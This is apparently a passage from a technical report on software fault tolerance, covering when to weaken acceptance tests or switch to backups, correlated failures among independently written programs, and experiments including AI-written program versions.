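The cost of switching, c, can change during operation. When hundreds of robotaxis ask for help in a power cut, each has to wait longer. If this raises c from 10 to 40, the total cost of switching to the more accurate backup rises from 15 to 45, and weakening the test becomes the lower-cost response. So a system that follows the rule may need to respond differently to the same dark junction during a city-wide outage than on a quiet night.

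Switching also becomes more attractive if the strict test can check the backup's result. Suppose the backup is wrong with probability 0.015, but the test catches 90% of its errors. The probability of an uncaught error is then 0.0015, so the expected harm falls from 15 to 1.5. The total expected loss from switching is then about 11.5, plus a little for the times the test rejects the backup's result and the system has to stop. This works only if the test checks results and does not reject the backup's correct answers.

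A degraded mode reduces H. A car travelling at 10 kilometres an hour has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 50. If harm falls in the same proportion, H drops from 1,000 to 40, and a p of 0.02 gives an expected harm of 0.8. Even if the delay from crossing slowly adds a loss of 5, weakening the test and slowing down has a total expected loss of 5.8, which is lower than that of either response at full speed.

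Stopping is a third option, with a cost s that includes the delay and any danger the stationary system creates. The system should choose whichever of the three has the lowest cost. In the table below, s is 12 at the kerb and 60 in the middle of a junction, where the car could block an ambulance or another vehicle could hit it.

| Situation | Weaken | Switch | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
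| Accurate backup (q = 0.005), kerb within reach | 20 | 15 | 12 | Stop |
| Accurate backup, car in the junction | 20 | 15 | 60 | Switch |
| Poorer backup (q = 0.015), kerb within reach | 20 | 25 | 12 | Stop |
| Poorer backup, car in the junction | 20 | 25 | 60 | Weaken |

If a system can reach a safe state, stopping results in the smallest loss, however accurate its backup is. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it must either weaken its acceptance test or switch to its backup.

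### Planned weakening

A higher threshold lets in more inputs without specifying what the system may then do. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed a way to state this in advance. Engineers list the constraints a program should satisfy, then specify the behaviour they will allow for each set of constraints that still holds. Herlihy and Wing call the result a relaxation lattice. Dropping a constraint leads to a looser specification, but two specifications that each drop a different constraint may be impossible to rank by looseness.

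The program follows its preferred specification as long as it can satisfy every constraint. If a change in its environment makes this impossible, the program may also behave in ways that are "undesired but tolerated". Herlihy and Wing apply the method to crashed computers, broken networks, programs that read a value too soon after another program wrote it, conflicts over shared data, and security breaches.

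One example is a queue from which several programs take items. The preferred rule is to take the oldest item. Suppose the queue holds *a*, *b* and *c*, in order of arrival, and one program has locked *a* while working on it. Under the preferred rule, a second program would have to wait. The relaxed rule lets it take the oldest unlocked item, *b*, but it still may not take *c* ahead of *b*.

With two constraints there are four specifications. A dispatcher that assigns orders to delivery robots could have these:

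| Constraints that still hold | Allowed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oldest first, and each order once | Robots deliver every order once, in sequence |
| Each order once | Robots may deliver orders out of sequence but never twice |
| Oldest first | Robots keep the sequence but may deliver an order twice |
| Neither | Robots may deliver orders out of sequence or twice, but only real orders |

The specification can also limit how far the behaviour may depart from the ideal. *Relaxation for Efficient Asynchronous Queues* (Baldwin, Hausman and colleagues, 2025) studies queues that may return a sufficiently old item instead of the oldest. In a common version, the program may take any of the first k + 1 items, so if k is 2, it may take the third item but not the fourth.

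Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, worked out such specifications for storage systems that keep old versions of their files. One of their examples is a collection of source code. Programmers updated its Perl package in January and March and its Python package in February and April, and then the system lost the March version of Perl. The system could offer the newest surviving version of every file, but this might combine one half of an update with the old version of the other half. Zhou and colleagues define three safer rules:

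- Under the strictest, users see the whole collection as it was in February, with Perl from January and Python from February. Since this version once existed, they can still build working software from it.
- A looser rule combines the January Perl with the April Python if the updates did not depend on each other.
- The loosest can also undo a command that connected the packages. If a command had read both packages to compile statistics, the system could ignore it, but the statistics might then no longer make sense.

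The loss is the number of commands missing from the version that users see. In the simple case without the statistics, the strictest rule loses two updates and the looser rule loses one. All three rules apply to reading data. Changing old data is harder, because the changes may conflict with the newer version if the system recovers it.

Waymo's rule of treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop resembles this planned weakening. Lowering the confidence a car needs to cross without a remote check would let more cars cross, but it would not specify which rules they still follow. Engineers can test a stated weaker behaviour before any car uses it and specify when the normal rule returns. If software changes a threshold during operation, it may accept inputs that nobody has examined. Engineers could avoid this by testing a few settings beforehand and limiting the software to those.

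The main difficulty with a relaxation lattice is its size. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) point out that the lattice grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and that engineers have to specify a response for every point. Ten constraints can produce 1,024 combinations. They suggest instead giving components a sensible default behaviour and analysing them in groups.

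*Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* gives the example of a lift. If the lift's drive controller does not receive a requested floor from the dispatcher, it stops at every floor. Passengers travel more slowly, but nobody had to write a separate response for each combination of failures that could stop the dispatcher's messages. In a seven-floor building, the lift has 91 components and about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations of working and failed parts. Setting aside the optional parts and those that must always work leaves 15 components and 32,768 combinations. The lift can still serve every floor in 2,315 of them.

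This analysis assumes that a failed component stops sending output, so it does not cover one that sends a plausible but wrong value, as a learned model may do with an unknown input. Engineers can use the relaxation lattice without foreseeing what will break a constraint, so it can cover unexpected causes. But it offers no protection if the unknown input violates a requirement that nobody listed.

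### Estimating the chances for inputs never seen

The decision rule depends on accurate estimates of p and q, which are hardest to obtain for unknown inputs. In the example, the limit c/H is 0.01, so an error of one percentage point in either estimate can reverse the decision. If p is near 0.02, engineers need about 750 examples to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If H were ten times larger, the limit would be 0.001, and estimating the same p to within 0.1 percentage point would require about 75,000 examples. All of them must be inputs that the original test rejects and the weakened test would pass. Engineers have no examples of a kind of input that has never occurred.

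Requests for remote confirmation can supply some of the missing data. Suppose workers agree with the car's judgement in 980 of 1,000 cases. If the workers are always right, this suggests that p is about 0.02. But when the car and the worker make the same mistake, it counts as agreement, so both look more accurate than they are. The data also come from past surprises, and the next one may be different.

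Engineers can still use an average over past surprises if future ones will be about as dangerous, but an attacker can make them more dangerous. If one in 50 of the newly accepted inputs is an attack that always succeeds against the primary, p rises from 0.02 to about 0.04, and the expected loss from weakening the test roughly doubles, to 40. Switching to the poorer backup, with an expected loss of 25, is then better, provided the attack doesn't also work on the backup.

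When engineers cannot estimate p, they can calculate how low it would have to be for weakening the test to be worthwhile. With c at 10 and q at 0.005, p must be below 0.015. They can then ask whether they have any reason to believe the primary is this accurate on inputs unlike its training data.

The estimate of q needs the same caution, because inputs that are difficult for the primary are often difficult for the backup too. A backup might be wrong on 0.5% of ordinary inputs but on 1.5% of those that the primary's test rejects. If engineers used the first figure, the rule would favour switching. But the true loss from switching is 25, so they would do better to weaken the test or, where the car can reach the kerb, to stop.

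## Probability models: when the backup fails on the same input

Suppose a primary and its backup each fail on one input in a thousand. They fail together on one in a million, the product of the two rates, only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of the primary makes a failure of the backup neither more nor less likely. The backup would then fail on only one in a thousand of the inputs on which the primary fails.

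Multiplying the failure probabilities is attractive because it greatly reduces testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand times. Confirming a rate of one in a million directly would take about 4.6 million. Mobileye, which develops driverless car technology, splits its perception system into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem, and multiplies their chances of missing a critical object. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, this reduces the validation data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

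### Why programs fail on the same inputs

In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can be expected to fail together even if separate teams write them without any contact. Their model considers all the programs that developers might write to a given specification. Each input x has a difficulty, θ(x), the chance that a program picked at random from this population fails on it. Suppose developers would write one of four programs, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. If the first three fail on an input and the fourth does not, that input's difficulty is 0.7.

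Two programs picked independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in service, written E, gives:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both systems would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise.

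Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of throws. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second.

The difference is much larger when a few inputs are far harder than the rest. Suppose that 99.9% of inputs are familiar, with a difficulty of 0.0001, and the other 0.1% are unknown inputs with a difficulty of 0.5. Then:

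E[θ] = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006

(E[θ])² ≈ 0.00000036

E[θ²] = 0.999 × 0.0001² + 0.001 × 0.5² ≈ 0.00025

In the model, the primary fails on about 600 inputs per million, 100 of them familiar and 500 unknown. The backup also fails on half of those 500 unknown inputs, so it fails in about 42% of the cases in which the primary has failed. Both therefore fail on 250 inputs per million, about 700 times the rate of one in three million that we would expect if their failures were independent.

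This backup is still useful, because it correctly handles 350 of the 600 inputs on which the primary fails. A third program from the same process would fail on 125 of the remaining 250. Melliar-Smith's conclusion that a third alternate adds almost nothing therefore depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

Systems that take a majority vote also need more programs than they would if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input makes more than a tenth of the program population fail. The vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but would need only five if failures were independent. If more than half of the population fails on an input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

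### What common failure does to the choice

By the comparison in the previous section, the system should weaken its test if pH < c + qH, where p and q are the error rates of the primary and the backup on the inputs being considered. In this example, the backup's average error rate is 0.0006, but q is about 0.42 on inputs where the primary has failed.

The result also depends on what the acceptance test checks. If it checks inputs and rejects exactly the unknown ones, the primary and the backup would each be wrong on half of them, so p and q are both 0.5. With the earlier values (H = 1,000 and c = 10), the expected loss is 500 for weakening the test and 510 for switching. Switching therefore has no benefit on average, and stopping is far better than either, even in the middle of a junction, where its loss is 60. If the test instead checks results and rejects only wrong ones, p is 1 and q is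 about 0.42. The expected loss is then 1,000 for weakening the test and about 427 for switching.

These figures come from an invented example and are sensitive to its assumptions. If the unknown inputs had a difficulty of 0.1, the backup would fail in only 5% of the cases in which the primary had failed. Engineers can rarely measure the difficulty of an input. Littlewood and colleagues note that this would require many independently written versions of the same program. The model also gives averages over possible programs, so a particular pair may never fail together or may always do so.

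Ordinary testing can improve each program while making the programs' failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. In the example above, suppose that testing removes every failure on familiar inputs but none on unknown ones. Each program then fails 500 times per million inputs instead of 600, but both still fail on the same input 250 times. The backup's failure rate when the primary fails therefore rises from 42% to 50%.

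### Alternates with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two different processes, which might use different algorithms, programming languages or tests. Each process has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes:

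E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be under independence.

Suppose that half of the unknown inputs in the example are scenes with snow and half are scenes with glare. In each row of the table, both programs fail about 600 times per million inputs:

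| Processes | Difficulty in snow (A, B) | Difficulty in glare (A, B) | Both fail, per million | Backup fails after primary fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 250 | 42% |
| Partly different | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 90 | 15% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.002% |

Only the last row has a negative covariance. The partly different programs still fail together 250 times as often as independence predicts, because both handle familiar inputs far better than unknown ones. Their failures are independent only if the alternate does no worse on the inputs the primary fails on than it does on average. Engineers therefore need to know which inputs an alternate fails on, as well as how often it fails.

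The backup's overall reliability matters too. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a backup with very different weaknesses from the primary's can be so unreliable that two programs from the primary's own development process would make a better pair. They also see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

A simpler alternate can share the primary's weaknesses. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault-Tolerance*, suggests three routines for tracking aircraft by radar. The primary is a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction and weights the two by their uncertainty. The first alternate is a simpler filter, and the last is dead reckoning, which extends the aircraft's previous course. A programming mistake in the Kalman filter is unlikely to recur in dead reckoning. But if the filter loses an aircraft because of a sharp turn, dead reckoning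 will probably do even worse, since it assumes the aircraft has not turned.

Different sensors give a better reason to expect different weaknesses, because radar works in glare that blinds a camera. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this argument applies to physical sensor failures but not to design faults in the programs that process the sensor data. If neither of two teams has considered a lorry lying on its side, the camera and radar programs may both ignore it. Mobileye's multiplication is valid only if such shared oversights are extremely rare.

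Real teams also share specifications, textbooks and test cases. In *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) extended the models to cover such links and found that completely isolating the teams is not always best. If one team discovers an error in the specification, telling the other team removes a likely cause of common failure. But the correction may also spread one team's view of the problem to the other, leading both to make the same new mistake.

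AI-written programs can also fail on the same input. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites shared training and ambiguous specifications as known reasons why programs written by different people fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes having a group of AI-written programs vote and measuring the improvement as a fraction of what would be expected if they failed independently. For the pair in the first row of the table, this ratio is about 58%, because the backup corrects 350 failures, compared with the nearly 600 expected under independence.

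### Replicas

A replica is the limiting case in which both programs are the same. A given program either fails on an input or does not, so its chance of failure on that input is 1 or 0. Squaring either number leaves it unchanged, so the chance that both copies fail equals the chance that one does. In the example, a replica would fail on all 600 inputs on which the primary fails. A design fault therefore makes both copies fail if they receive the same input in the same state, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

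Comparing the copies' outputs does not reveal the problem either. Salako and Strigini note that identical copies may produce wrong results that are plausible and consistent with each other. An acceptance test that checks only for disagreement would accept these results.

Identical hardware can have the same weakness. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system that works if at least one of two similar pumps starts. If one pump has failed, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the extreme case, every such pump fails in a tenth of all conditions and none fails in the rest, so a system with two pumps fails exactly as often as a system with one.

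A replica can help if its state or input differs slightly from the primary's. Littlewood and colleagues report that Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines, survived 82% of failures caused by software. Many of these faults appeared only in particular internal states, which the two machines did not reach at the same time. They also describe an experiment in which researchers reran a failed program on a slightly altered input. Depending on the fault, the chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%. A replica might recover from a flash of glare, for example, by processing the next camera image.

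### A simple backup that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which engineers may multiply two probabilities even though some inputs are harder than others. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

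The argument has five steps:

1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, because either can bring the reactor to a safe state.
2. The complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen occasion with probability p_A.
3. The simple channel, B, is either perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, or imperfect. The probability that it is imperfect is p_B.
4. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
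5. Whether B is perfect is settled once it has been built, and does not depend on which input arrives. Given p_A, learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the chance that A fails on the next input.

The chance of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B. This bound holds even for difficult inputs, because step 4 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every input that defeats A. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain a version of the argument with two urns. A draw from the first urn selects an input, and an independent draw from the second selects the program that developers happened to write for B.

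In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same evidence may change an assessor's opinion of both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common fault makes the whole system fail. The limit becomes approximately:

C + p_A × p_B

The suggested values are 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for p_A and 0.01 for p_B, which give a total failure probability of 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 0.0001 would make their product one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

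The same reasoning applies to a form of acceptance test in which a simple monitor watches a complex program and raises an alarm. If engineers have proved that the test detects every violation of a safety rule, they can multiply the program's failure rate by the small chance that their proof or its assumptions are wrong. If the system loosened the test during operation, they could no longer do this without a new proof, because the original proof doesn't cover the weakened test.

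The main objection is that p_B is a judgement. Engineers can estimate p_A by counting failures in realistic tests, but they build channel B only once, and Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience in assessing the probability that such a channel is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests does not increase confidence that B is perfect, because a channel with a tiny failure rate could produce the same record. They propose claiming only that B's failure rate is below some very small number, which adds at most that number to the limit.

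A channel can also meet its specification perfectly and still be unsafe, because the specification itself may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier, but a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. The backup warning therefore depended on the same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer as the switch between the computers.

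On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor rejected accurate data because it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling faster than that, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. A higher limit would have accepted the true readings, but it could also have let through false ones from a faulty connection. Littlewood and Rushby doubted that the available data allowed a better plausibility check. They suggested other design changes, such as checksums, which can detect data corrupted in transmission however unusual the aircraft's motion is.

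## Experiments with independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows why separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but not how often real programs do so. Researchers have measured this by having many people, and more recently many language models, write the same program and then running all the versions on the same inputs. Other experiments have examined the checks that programmers write, and servers that keep running after an error.

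### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment. It concerned N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run at the same time and the system uses the majority's answer. Like switching to an alternate, this works only if the versions seldom fail together.

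Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output values differed from those of a reference program. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

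The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, and on two inputs eight did. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate to calculate P, the chance that two or more versions fail on a given input if their failures are unrelated. With n inputs and K observed joint failures, the test statistic is:

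z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P))

The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of joint failures, nP, at 127 if the programs failed independently. The observed number was 1,255, which gives a z of about 100, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

In the same data, the versions failed 18,962 times in total, or 702 times each on average. Suppose a system used one version as its primary and another, picked at random, as its backup, with a test that caught every failure. The backup would then fail on about 1.8% of the inputs on which the primary failed. This is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but switching would still correct about 98% of the primary's failures. This average somewhat overstates the benefit of a backup, because one very faulty version accounts for half of all the failures, and in at least 87%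 of its failures no other version failed.

Pairs of versions varied greatly in how often the backup would have helped. Version 7 failed 71 times, and versions 12 and 14 failed on all 71 of those inputs, so neither would have corrected any of its failures. Versions 21 and 24 failed on none of them. It also matters which version is the primary. Version 12 failed 427 times, and version 7 as its backup would have corrected 356 of those failures.

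Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. A program can recognise three points on a straight line by the angle they form at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification.

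### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. They also objected to the small size of the program, the limited testing and the use of students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method of UCLA's earlier experiments, and that their programs failed less often than UCLA's where UCLA had published failure rates. The UCLA experiment that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed independently. Programs can also fail together because of different faults, if the same input triggers both.

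A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The table compares these results with those of an earlier experiment by Kelly and a 2026 repeat in which AI coding agents wrote the programs.

| Experiment | Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, three programs voting | Reduction |
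|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 702 | 37 | 19 times |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Kelly | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 | 1.4 times |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Voting was worthwhile in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but three programs voting failed 37 times per million inputs, when they would have failed about once if their failures had been independent. Kelly's experiment is hard to compare with the others because it used only 100 inputs, which he may have chosen for their difficulty. If he did, the small gain suggests that voting may help little on unknown inputs, since they are likely to be difficult too.

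One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if most versions make the same error, because otherwise the disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system has a safe state. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs side by side and switched the signals to red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310's flap control also used two programs and disconnected itself if they differed by too much for too long, which was acceptable because the aircraft could land safely without it. Different wrong answers are harmless in these designs, and only matching errors go undetected.

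More thorough testing may not solve the problem. In a later experiment with eight versions of a program, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused versions to fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Experiments also cannot establish independence at the reliability aircraft require, roughly one critical failure in a billion hours. Confirming so low a rate directly would take billions of hours of testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence at that level. Knight and Leveson could reject independence with a million tests only because joint failures were so frequent.

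### Recovery blocks in a naval system

The launch interceptor experiment used a reference program to identify which versions had failed, but a working system has to rely on its own acceptance test. Anderson, Barrett and colleagues (1985) studied this more realistic case at Newcastle University by adding software fault tolerance based on recovery blocks to a naval command and control system. They tested the system in various simulated battles over three phases of experiments and found that its reliability improved significantly.

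A command system is harder to restore than a sorting routine because its processes constantly exchange data. Suppose a tracking process passes a ship's position to a second process, which ranks threats and sends the ranking to a third. If a test rejects the position, all three must return to an earlier state, and so must any other processes they have exchanged data with. Simcox warns that this "domino" effect can return the whole system to its initial state. The usual remedy is to plan groups of processes that save their states together and communicate only with each other until all have passed their tests.

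The Newcastle result is evidence that switching can work in a large program with imperfect tests, but one system in simulated battles cannot show how general the benefit is. The faults were also software mistakes, which a differently written alternate may well avoid. If a sensor had reported a decoy as a ship, every alternate would have received the same misleading data.

### Checks written by programmers

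In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) studied the tests themselves by asking 24 programmers to write checks for the launch interceptor problem. The programmers first worked from the specification alone, then each received an existing version of the program and added checks to its code.

Some programmers were much better at writing checks than others. Some checks were in the wrong place and missed errors they might otherwise have caught, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Each false alarm is a new fault in a program that may have been working correctly. These results do not support Melliar-Smith's expectation that faults in tests would be rare.

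The checks also found faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. A check can test intermediate values inside the program, while a vote compares only the final answers. On 100,000 new inputs, the checks and the votes revealed the same number of faults, but not the same ones. A check that could detect a fault did so every time the fault caused an error, while a vote caught only some of the resulting failures, presumably because the other versions were sometimes wrong as well.

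A system that switches to a backup could therefore benefit from both kinds of test, although each additional check may add false rejections.

### Servers that carry on after a memory error

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes the closest experiment to weakening an acceptance test. C programs keep text in fixed-size areas of memory. If a program writes past the end of an area, it may overwrite other data or let an attacker take control. The cautious approach is to check every memory access and stop the program at the first illegal one. Rinard and colleagues kept the checks but let the program continue after an illegal access. Their system discarded illegal writes and returned invented values for illegal reads.

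The experiments used five programs with known memory errors: the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and the file manager Midnight Commander. The modified versions of all five continued to serve their users after receiving inputs that triggered the errors. A message with an unusual sender field stopped the strictly checked version of Pine before the user could read any mail, and again at each restart because the message was still in the mailbox. The modified version cut the sender's name short in the list of messages and otherwise worked normally. The modified version of Sendmail dropped the excess characters from an attacker's overlong address, and its ordinary error handling then rejected the address.

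Strict checking made Sendmail unusable even without an attack. The program made a harmless memory error every time it woke up to look for work, so the strict version stopped at once. The check correctly identified an illegal access, but stopping did more harm than the error.

The main objection to carrying on is that it can hide damage. In *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, a report for NASA, Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984) point out that a fault that writes to arbitrary addresses can change values anywhere in a program's memory. Engineers may not notice until much later, and cannot easily tell how far the damage has spread. Discarding illegal writes prevents this kind of damage, but the program loses whatever it was trying to store. The loss matters if the data is the last digits of a payment, but hardly at all if it is the end of a sender's name. Invented values can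 also keep a program from finishing. Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of a memory area for a slash, and would have searched forever if the invented values had never included one, so the researchers varied them.

The method suits servers because they handle each request mostly separately, so an error in one rarely affects the next. But a vehicle's controller calculates each position partly from the previous one, so an invented value could distort its steering long after the original error. Engineers using the method in a controller would need to limit how long a doubtful value can influence it, for example by replacing that value with a fresh sensor reading.

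### Programs written by language models

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, but language models can now produce dozens cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. It used 23 models in five coding tools, and each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input trial, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs.

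The remaining faults coincided much more. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. This measure counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so it is misleading to compare this excess, less than fourfold, with the tenfold excess of 1986. Within each language, there were 419 joint failures, 17 to 155 times the expected number. The results of the three-program votes imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If one of these 18 were the primary, a backup picked at random from the other 47 would have a 36% chance of failing on those inputs too. This explains why voting reduced failures only threefold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs.

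The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. In another case, the specification was ambiguous, and two reasonable ways of comparing angles gave different answers in borderline cases.

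In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI programs more directly. They took thousands of solutions that people had submitted to a website for three programming puzzles before language models were in common use, and had 14 models solve the same puzzles. They calculated the ratio of a single program's failure rate to a pair's, counting a pair as failed only if both programs fail on the same input. This corresponds to a recovery block with a perfect acceptance test. A ratio of 200 means the backup fails on one in 200 of the inputs on which the primary fails.

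Whether human or AI pairs did better depended on the puzzle. In the 3n+1 puzzle, among programs that failed on average once in 10,000 inputs, the ratio was 168 for pairs of human programs and 3,345 for pairs of AI programs. It would be 10,000 if failures were independent. In the other two puzzles, at an average of one failure in 100,000 inputs, human pairs had the higher ratio, with 2,093 against 1,206 in one and 212 against 119 in the other. In the latter puzzle, AI pairs had the higher ratio among still more reliable programs. Pairs of one human and one AI program usually did best, with a ratio of 6,342 in the 3n+1 puzzle.

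These ratios partly reflect how rare faulty programs were. Suppose one program in 200 has a certain fault that makes it fail on 2% of inputs, and all the others are perfect. The average failure rate is then one in 10,000 and the ratio is 200, although every faulty program fails on the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues warn about extreme values. One combination of human programs and weaker AI programs reached a ratio of more than 2.9 million, mainly because the human programs were so reliable.

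In the 3n+1 puzzle, a program receives two numbers and has to examine every number between them. The human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases. If the tests used each possible pair once, the first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 cases. Many programmers probably overlooked these inputs because they assumed that the smaller number would come first. The commercial models failed on these cases only about 2.5% of the time. They may have learned from online discussions of the puzzle that the larger number can come first, so the comparison may not hold for a new task.

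*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers far more tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. But the best pair of models solved 97% of the problems when their programs voted, while the strongest model alone solved 98%. An engineer who has one very good program may therefore gain nothing from adding weaker ones and taking a vote.

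On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often shared the same underlying mistake.

One reason for the overlap is that models learn from the same human code, including its mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) asked seven older models to complete code in places where people had made errors, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. The test was hard because it used bug-prone code, and newer models may do better. But the result suggests that an AI-written program is not automatically a good backup for a human-written one.

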